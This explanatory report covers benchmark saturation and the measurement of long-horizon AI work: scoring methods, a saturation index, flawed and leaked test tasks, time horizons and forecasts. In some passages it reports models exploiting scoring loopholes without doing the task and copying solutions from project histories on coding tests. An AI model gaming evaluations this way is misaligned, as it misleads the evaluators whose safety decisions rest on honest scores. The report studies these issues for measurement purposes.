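# Benchmark saturation and the measurement of long-horizon AI work

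## What benchmarks measure and what long-horizon work is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every AI system attempts the same tasks under the same rule, so researchers can compare a new model's score with those of older models. GPQA, a well-known benchmark from late 2023, consists of graduate-level science questions. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research institute Epoch AI, said in a 2026 podcast that GPQA's makers had experts try one another's questions and confirmed that physicists found the chemistry questions hard.

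To run such a test, an evaluator sends each question to a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), compares the replies with an answer key and reports the share that are correct. Marking gets harder as tasks become less like exam questions. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, sorts them by who or what does the marking: an ordinary program, another language model, or a person. Nearly all traditional benchmarks rely on a program, which restricts them to checkable tasks, whose results a program can mark right or wrong quickly and cheaply. A sum with one correct answer and code that has to pass a set of tests are both checkable, but a business plan is not. Human marking used to be far too expensive for benchmarks with a thousand items, though a few smaller recent ones depend on it.

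### Agents and human baselines

Many current benchmarks test agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so that they can act, see the result and act again. An agent repairing a program might search the files, run the program to reproduce the error, edit a line, run the tests and, if they still fail, try a different edit. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools and manages the loop.

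*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a periodically updated page from the nonprofit testing organisation METR, describes how it evaluates a model. Staff first try the model on a small practice set, choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six independent times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and the amount of text it may process. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model scored points through a loophole without doing the task, and human reviewers correct those scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A published score therefore depends on the scaffold and limits as well as the model, and a different setup can change it.

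A percentage score also doesn't show how hard the tasks were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on its method, argued that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores remained unclear, and addressed this by timing people on the same tasks. A human baseline is a skilled person's measured attempt at a benchmark task, which evaluators use to rate the task's difficulty. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. When several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours, compared with two and a half for the ordinary mean.

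These conventions affect the results. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), said that it leaves failed human attempts out of the average because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the failures back in, which raised the models' time horizons (the task lengths at which METR predicts a 50 percent success rate) by 28 to 47 percent.

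The baseline also depends on what the person knew beforehand. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would, and someone who already knows it would usually need less time for the same job.

### Task length, running time and number of steps

Task length here means the time a skilled person needs for a task, not the time the AI takes. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can work unattended for eight hours. A long run also does not prove that the task was long, because an agent can spend many hours failing at something a person would finish in a few.

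The number of steps in a task is also distinct from its length. Agents often take fewer actions than people on the same task, because they have less to look up and can write in one attempt a program that a person would write, run and correct several times. A task with many steps is also not necessarily long. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

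Task length is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again.

### Long-horizon agency

Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through days or months of steps that depend on each other, while noticing and fixing errors. Two jobs show how much such work differs from the usual benchmark task.

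A customer reports that an online shop charges tax twice on returned goods. The programmer who picks up the report has the code and a description of the fault, and knows the work is done when the double charge disappears and the existing tests still pass. The repair takes 20 minutes, and a wrong guess wastes two or three of them.

The same programmer then takes over a research project that has been failing for a year, with three months to rescue it. Nobody knows what is wrong, though the data, the instrument or the original idea may be at fault. The programmer has to read a predecessor's notes and decide which of them to distrust, get information from busy colleagues, choose an experiment that will take two weeks, and then choose the next one based on an ambiguous result. If a mislabelled file goes unnoticed in week two, all the work that depends on it will be wrong by week nine, and no test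 will have failed. The best outcome might be a recommendation to abandon the project, and it may take years to learn whether that was good advice.

METR counts 167 working hours in a month, so three months come to about 500 hours, or 1,500 times the length of the repair. But the two jobs differ in more than length. Kwa writes that METR's own tasks differ from ordinary work in that they require little background knowledge, have clear specifications, and are less messy. They are also self-contained and include no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most months-long work involves collaboration. For that reason, Kwa writes, there is no right answer to what a three-year time horizon would mean. It could describe a system that replaces an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one that does the whole job alone.

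### Definitions of AGI that depend on sustained work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, AI that matches skilled people at most or all cognitive work. Definitions differ, partly in how much long-horizon work they require.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a 2023 post, the researcher Richard Ngo built duration into the definition of AGI. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when the experts have a fixed time, t, for each task. The AI has no time limit. This makes AGI a scale on which a system can advance, whereas most other definitions set a single threshold.

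| Time the experts have | Examples of what the system must do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects in images, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, diagnose a patient, write a short article |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, review a scientific paper, develop an app |
| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise a large project, make a scientific discovery |
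| 1 year | Almost everything |

The scale stops at a year because, in Ngo's view, people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that do not require a grasp of the whole. Ngo expected progress along the scale to be hard. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for humans, and the longer a language model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also uses more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect less data from it.

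Steven Byrnes, another researcher, objected in the comments that the length of a task matters less than what the person does with the time. Byrnes had once spent a month or two on the early design of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, Byrnes had developed concepts specific to that device and could immediately list the consequences of any proposed change. Summarising a 10,000-page book also takes a month, and Byrnes expected AI to manage that soon, but inventing concepts for an unfamiliar machine seemed permanently beyond language models. Ngo replied that AI would not master all tasks of equal length at the same time, only closer together than one would otherwise expect, and that a month of expert work on a summary involves more conceptual exploration than Byrnes acknowledged.

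OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The definition sets no duration, but the words "autonomous" and "work" imply sustained effort, since much paid work consists of responsibilities that run for months. People disagree about how much this requires. When the commentator Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, met the definition, Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a practical trial in which the candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets the same tools as a remote employee, including a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom.

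Some definitions of AGI don't consider the length of work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into separate abilities following a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. A battery of short tests could come much closer to determining whether an AI meets this definition than whether it reaches Ngo's one-month level.

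### Why short tests leave the matter open

Burnham of Epoch AI advises inferring from a high score only that the model can do tasks like those in the benchmark. GPQA's tasks are self-contained science questions at graduate level. In the same conversation, Adamczewski admitted to having expected high scores to mean more. If told in 2020 that AI would one day answer half of such questions correctly, Adamczewski would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than followed.

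The same caution applies to tests with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A time horizon of eight hours, a full working day, is very different from Ngo's one-day level. It means that a model has even odds of success at that length on one family of tasks, while Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks and requires the system to beat most experts. Horizons also vary by subject. In an earlier comparison that METR cites, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software. When the best horizons were about an hour, *Where's my ten minute AGI* similarly argued that nobody should be surprised to find much shorter real-world tasks that AI had yet to automate.

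Results on short tasks are compatible with models being either good or bad at long work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also commented on Ngo's post, expected that systems which had mastered everything people do in about half an hour would need only a little more training to handle much longer tasks. If he is right, high scores on short tasks are an early sign of long-horizon agency. But models with the same scores could have a lasting weakness at long tasks if Ngo's worries about coherence and training data are correct.

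Most benchmark tasks are short. Even in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a suite meant to measure long work, only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. Many benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning that models fail few of their tasks. If most benchmarks will soon be saturated and consist mainly of short tasks, it is unclear what their scores can show about AGI.

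Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies under which they justify releasing a model partly by showing that it cannot do certain dangerous things, such as carry out AI research by itself. A model that fails a short, simplified version of such a job, despite a serious effort to get the best out of it, is unlikely to manage the real one, but passing the short version doesn't show that it can. Low scores can therefore support a claim that a model is safe because it is incapable, while high scores remove that support even if the model still can't do the real job.

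By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the relevant tests, so Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no. Another substitute for test scores is an assessment by outside evaluators with access to a company's internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

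## How a benchmark saturates

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are so close together that chance could explain the differences, and are also near the ceiling, the highest score that models can reach in practice. This definition is stricter than common usage, since people often call a benchmark saturated once the best scores look high. If the leading scores are this close together but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can be temporary, because a new kind of model may pull ahead and make the test useful again.

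Matching human performance isn't a condition for saturation. Two models can both outscore people on a test and still differ clearly from each other, and many benchmarks have no reliable human scores.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues express saturation as a number between 0 and 1, which they calculate from published leaderboards. Any score is partly luck, since a different set of questions would have produced a slightly different result. The standard error is an estimate of how large this effect is. For a model that answers a share s of n questions correctly, they calculate it as

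SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

The textbook formula sets α to 1 and so divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 and divide by the square root of n, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. The benchmarks they study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Under the textbook formula, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

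The next step is to divide the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, by the gap's standard error. The comparison uses the fifth-best score because most leaderboards list only five to seven recent, capable models.

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

S = exp(−R²)

When the gap is much smaller than the noise, R is near 0 and the index S is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if S is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that.

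Suppose that the best model on a 500-question benchmark scores 94 percent and the fifth best 90 percent. The result depends heavily on α:

| α | 500 questions count as | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38 points | 0.10 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 22 | 8.1 points | 0.49 | 0.78 | High |
| 1 | 500 | 1.7 points | 2.34 | 0.004 | Very low |

The same leaderboard can count as almost completely saturated or hardly saturated at all, depending on α, and no statistical theory supports 0.5 as the right value. Setting α to 0.5 makes the noise look 4.7 times as large as the textbook value in a 500-question test, and ten times as large in a 10,000-question test. With the textbook setting, the four-point gap would pass the usual 95 percent significance test, which requires R above 1.96. S is therefore a rough measure of how crowded the top of a leaderboard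 is, and a high value doesn't prove that the models are equally good.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the results. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the 60 benchmarks in their study stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3 percent kept the same label. With α at 0, the figures were 0.88 and 23.3 percent. Using the third-best score instead of the fifth gave 0.92 and 48.3 percent. They report that most of the benchmarks that changed label moved only one place, whereas the example above moves three. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the labels, which any count of saturated benchmarks relies on.

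The index also has no separate term for the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, has an S of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79 percent. This counts as stagnation under the paper's own definitions. The formula can even move S in the wrong direction, raising it when scores are further from 100 percent. If the two scores in the example were 52 and 48 percent, S would rise from 0.78 to 0.93, because s(1 − s) is largest at 50 percent.

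### Results for 60 benchmarks

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Most of the benchmarks appear in major developers' own reports, so the results mainly describe popular benchmarks. Some leaderboards were out of date or left out new models.

Saturation was only modestly more common among older benchmarks. Of those less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those over five years old. The trend was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, treats it as suggestive only. Age looked more important in a regression that included all the benchmarks' properties, where age and test size had the most consistent effects, but that regression fitted many properties to only 60 cases. Citations had no significant association with saturation once Akhtar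 and colleagues controlled for age.

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for S includes the number of questions, n, so the larger of two tests with the same scores automatically gets a lower S. Larger tests also have a real benefit, since more questions can pick up smaller differences between models.

Some benchmark makers keep their questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to detect anything but a very large benefit. That is too few to support their conclusion that secrecy alone offers no lasting protection. Their result on answer formats is firmer, because it compares 28 benchmarks with a fixed choice of answers to 31 with open-ended answers. The two groups were of similar age and about equally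 saturated.

Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks also seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explains much of the difference. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing the questions regularly, though their examples give mixed support. Besides LiveBench, they discuss LiveCodeBench, whose makers also keep adding to it and whose S was 0.77.

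### Why scores converge

The index doesn't show why a benchmark is saturated. The most welcome reason is that models have mastered the skill. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and writing. On the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, the best scores were all nearly perfect. Most of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but their top scores were well below the maximum.

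Majumdar's explanation is that a writing prompt has no single correct answer, because tastes differ and no amount of extra information would settle which text is best. If that is right, even an ideal model would always score below 100 percent on these tests. But the same pattern would appear if today's models all had similar weaknesses as writers, in which case later models could score higher.

Wrong answer keys also lower the score that a perfect model can reach. If 5 percent of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores about 95 percent, and people get used to dismissing the last few failures as noise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected questions from 15 popular benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still made mistakes, even on elementary-school word problems.

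Errors spread when benchmark makers reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses answers from 114 models to find wrong answer keys among about 21,000 questions in seven benchmarks. More capable models are usually more likely to match the key, so if they match it less often than weaker models do, the key is probably wrong. About 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious keys were judged wrong, though mostly by another language model. On a question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

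Bad keys can also help to expose contamination, which means that test questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data. A model that often agrees with wrong keys may have learned them. Land and Bikel found this pattern in Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers, usually to help train them). It agreed with 78 percent of the wrong keys, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Its training data included 40 million comparisons from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the test. Another possible explanation is that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark without any leak. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

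Such tuning can happen in good faith. Developers use popular benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, and over several years this favours versions that suit the test's format. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that this repeated exposure explains why older benchmarks are more saturated, but their data can't establish the cause.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Several of these causes combined in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming agents. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, described the tasks as simple bug fixes in familiar projects. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed those they judged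 faulty.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress, the company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). The most common problem was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix, for example by requiring a function name that the task description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

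Those 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark, well above the earlier error-rate estimate of 5 to 10 percent given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, only three points above the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the project's later release notes. The flawed test favoured a model that had been exposed to the answer, so the leak raised the score.

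OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both for one task from its ID alone.

Memorised answers don't fully explain the high scores, though. *System Card*, a Hacker News post that compares published results (be7a, 2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent in April 2026. That leaves only about 30 failures, so the model must have passed roughly 50 or more of the 82 flawed tasks. *Section 6*, a third-party summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's report on the model, notes that the model's gains held up after Anthropic filtered out answers the model had probably memorised.

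Many of the flawed tasks were therefore not impossible. Better programming, good guesses about the hidden tests and some memorised fixes could all have contributed, and the published evidence isn't enough to separate their effects. Scores also depend on the test setup. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools, software environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher.

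OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. A model that failed every broken task could have scored no higher than about 70 percent. Some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes, so faulty marking can raise scores as well as lower them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the firm had caught some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

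### Earlier benchmarks

Benchmarks were saturating before today's chatbots existed. The first three benchmarks below came to leave little room for higher scores or were followed by harder successors, and the last two have scores from both the start and end of saturation.

| Benchmark | Year | Content | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | Recognising objects in photographs | Most new models now score near the ceiling |
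| GLUE | 2018 | Understanding English sentences | A harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019 |
| MMLU | 2020 | Multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | A harder version, MMLU-Pro, followed in 2024 |
| MATH-500 | 2021 | Competition mathematics | From 6.9 percent in the original paper to between 98.2 and 99.2 percent for the five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data |
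| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | Graduate-level science | From 38.8 percent in the original paper to between 91.3 and 94.5 percent for four leading models in April 2026 |

Burnham, of Epoch AI, considers GPQA a success because it did not saturate until the winter of 2025, two years after its release. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, quickly saturated some mathematics benchmarks but did not immediately saturate GPQA. MATH-500's near-perfect scores are harder to interpret because Akhtar and colleagues list that benchmark as contaminated.

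### The loss of upper bounds

Evaluators can roughly estimate the limit of a model's ability if it fails some of the harder questions on a sound test. If it answers almost everything correctly, they learn only that the limit is at least as high as the test can measure.

In a simple version of item response theory, the statistical method that Land and Bikel used, the probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is a positive number for how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a model answers every question correctly, a higher θ always fits the results better, so there is no finite best estimate of its ability. If it gets one question wrong, the estimate is finite but depends heavily on that answer, which might reflect a careless mistake or an error in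 the answer key.

Upper bounds on capability matter most for safety policies that rely on a model's failures as evidence of what it cannot do. METR's task suite, one of the main sources of such evidence, is also nearing saturation. An upper bound can also prove unreliable well before scores approach the maximum. When the best models scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, about 100 tasks appeared to be beyond them, but OpenAI's audit then found flaws in most of the difficult tasks it examined.

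Burnham replies that saturation is not a problem, and that even a test that models saturate on the day of its release is useful because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation of a valid benchmark as good news, since it can mean that models have mastered the task. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a saturated test may still serve as a coarse filter, even if it can no longer rank the leading models reliably. All these uses need only a lower bound on ability, not the upper bound that those safety policies require.

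## How saturation is forecast and how the forecasts have done

Forecasters have three main ways to estimate when a benchmark will saturate. They fit a curve to its past scores, put many benchmarks and models on one scale and extend the trend in ability, or collect and combine people's predictions. All three usually give the best score expected by a certain date. Saturation in the strict sense also depends on how close the leading models' scores are, which forecasters rarely try to predict.

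### Fitting an S-curve

The best scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time. They stay near zero while the test is too hard for every model, climb quickly once some questions come within reach, and level off near the ceiling. A straight line through the steep part would soon pass 100 percent, so forecasters often use a logistic curve instead:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

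Here s is the best score at time t, t₀ is the date when it reaches 50 percent, and k sets how fast the score rises. Converting each score to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), turns the curve into a straight line that rises by k per unit of time. Scores of 10, 50 and 90 percent have log-odds of −2.2, 0 and 2.2.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name, the best model scored 8 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

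| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | −2.44 |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | 1.06 |
| June 2027 (projected) | 90% | 2.20 |

The log-odds rose by 3.50 in 22 months, or about 0.16 a month. At that pace, the remaining 1.14 would take seven more months, so the best score would reach 90 percent in mid-2027.

This estimate is fragile because any two points lie on some logistic curve, so the fit can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. The score would reach 90 percent around April 2027 if the pace doubled from the first half of the period to the second, and around October if it halved.

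The two scores also come from different conditions, since Claude Fable 5.2 had tools and the models in the original paper did not. If tools added ten points, Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored 64.2 percent without them, and a projection based only on scores without tools would not reach 90 percent until late 2027.

Errors in the answer key could matter even more. If they capped scores at 85 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 would already be close to the cap, and the projected seven months of progress would not happen. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, and scores on it don't belong on the same curve.

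Saturation is hardest to forecast before scores start rising steeply. When every score is close to zero, a curve that starts rising steeply next year fits the data almost as well as one that does so in five years.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark tracks progress for only a few years. To follow it for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on three numbers:

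score = σ(a(C − D))

This is the item response formula again, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, with C for the model's ability and D for the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, is high if the questions are about equally hard and low if they range from easy to very hard. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 4, a model scores 88 percent if its ability is half a unit above the difficulty and 12 percent if it is half a unit below.

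A computer program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because models tested on two benchmarks link the difficulties of both. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

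The program is not given release dates, yet the best models' abilities rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI's regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

The formula also shows why benchmarks are useful for such a short time. A score of 10 percent requires a(C − D) = −ln 9, or about −2.2, and 90 percent requires +2.2. Ability therefore has to rise by 4.4/a between the two. If it grows by g units a year, this takes

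4.4 / (a × g) years.

The length of the window does not depend on the difficulty D. Making every question harder only delays the window's start, by about 1.8 years per unit of difficulty at the average pace. To make the window longer, the benchmark's makers need questions with a wider range of difficulty, which lowers the value of a.

| Slope a | Years from 10% to 90% at 0.55 units a year | At 0.69 units a year |
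|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The faster rate is Ho and colleagues' estimate for progress after spring 2024, which they found was nearly twice as fast as before. This estimate is less certain than the average rate, because their method also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. For Humanity's Last Exam, the two scores above imply a window of about 2.3 years.

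The index predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, explaining 81 percent of the variation on average for those with more than 40 scores. But one number can't show that a model is strong in one subject and weak in another. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found a similar split between two newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall on Epoch's index, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed the Claude model by three points on software engineering.

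Nearly all scores on new, very hard benchmarks are close to zero, and Ho and colleagues suspected that this made their method overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty. They placed FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, well beyond the abilities of late-2025 models. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on a revised version.

### The case for early saturation

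The argument that most standard benchmarks will fill up within a few years has four premises.

One way to forecast saturation is to look at how quickly past benchmarks saturated. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and the earlier examples in mathematics and science fit this pattern. But the best-known benchmarks are unrepresentative, because developers concentrate on widely reported tests. Akhtar and colleagues studied mostly popular benchmarks, and even there, nearly half of those over five years old were not saturated.

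Another premise is that each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, which makes the slope high and the window short. Benchmark makers could avoid this by mixing easy and very hard tasks, or by scoring the quality of a result without a low maximum. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, takes the second approach. A strong reference solution scores 1, but the highest possible average is about 1.8. However, a wide range only delays saturation. METR's time-horizon suite had tasks ranging from a few seconds to many hours, and it was still nearly saturated by March 2026.

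The argument also depends on developers being able to train models directly on the kinds of task in benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This is easiest when a program can do the scoring, as it can in most benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, possibly because developers had not focused their training on that test's setup, though there was too little early data to be confident. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described models completing software projects that would take people months or years, when success was easy to check.

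This premise is the best supported of the four, but it gives little reason to expect early saturation on tests that require human judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Finally, progress has to continue at about its present speed, which depends on investment. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, the window would then last 3.7 years instead of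 two. But AI systems could also speed up AI research, which would shorten the window.

The case is therefore strong for popular benchmarks whose tasks are checkable and similar in difficulty. It is much weaker for tests that rely on human judgement or that developers have little reason to target.

### Contests and surveys

Human forecasters can account for things a fitted curve leaves out, such as a rumoured model or a new training method. Their forecasts have had mixed results, with large errors in both directions.

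In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years. They gave a probability for each range of scores, and the payment rule rewarded them for giving the probabilities they believed.

The first results appeared in Steinhardt (2022), *AI forecasting one year in*. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7 percent, and the actual best was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1 percent, and the result was about 68 percent. Both results were far above the range forecasters had considered likely, and they had not expected MATH scores to pass 50 percent until 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than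 forecast on a video-recognition test and slower on a test of resistance to images altered to fool the model.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck, because a Google model called Minerva set the record on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so a day earlier the same forecast would have been too high. Still, a separate group that Steinhardt paid to make a forecast had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 percent by 2026, four years after the question closed.

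Forecasts improved the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups and ranked his own predictions about level with those of the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform. AI experts in a separate tournament ranked next, followed by that tournament's "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on other subjects. Hypermind, which again badly underestimated MMLU scores, came last. The order of the tournament groups was provisional because they had forecast scores for 2024, so Steinhardt could only compare their forecasts with Metaculus's later predictions.

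By 2025 some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projected a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was about 75 percent that August and below 81 percent at the end of the year. A model passed 85 percent by April 2026, so the scenario was early by less than a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had seemed to be fairly good arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. METR estimated a little over two hours for GPT-5, which was released that month.

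Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a larger comparison from the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025. The figures in brackets include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
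| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

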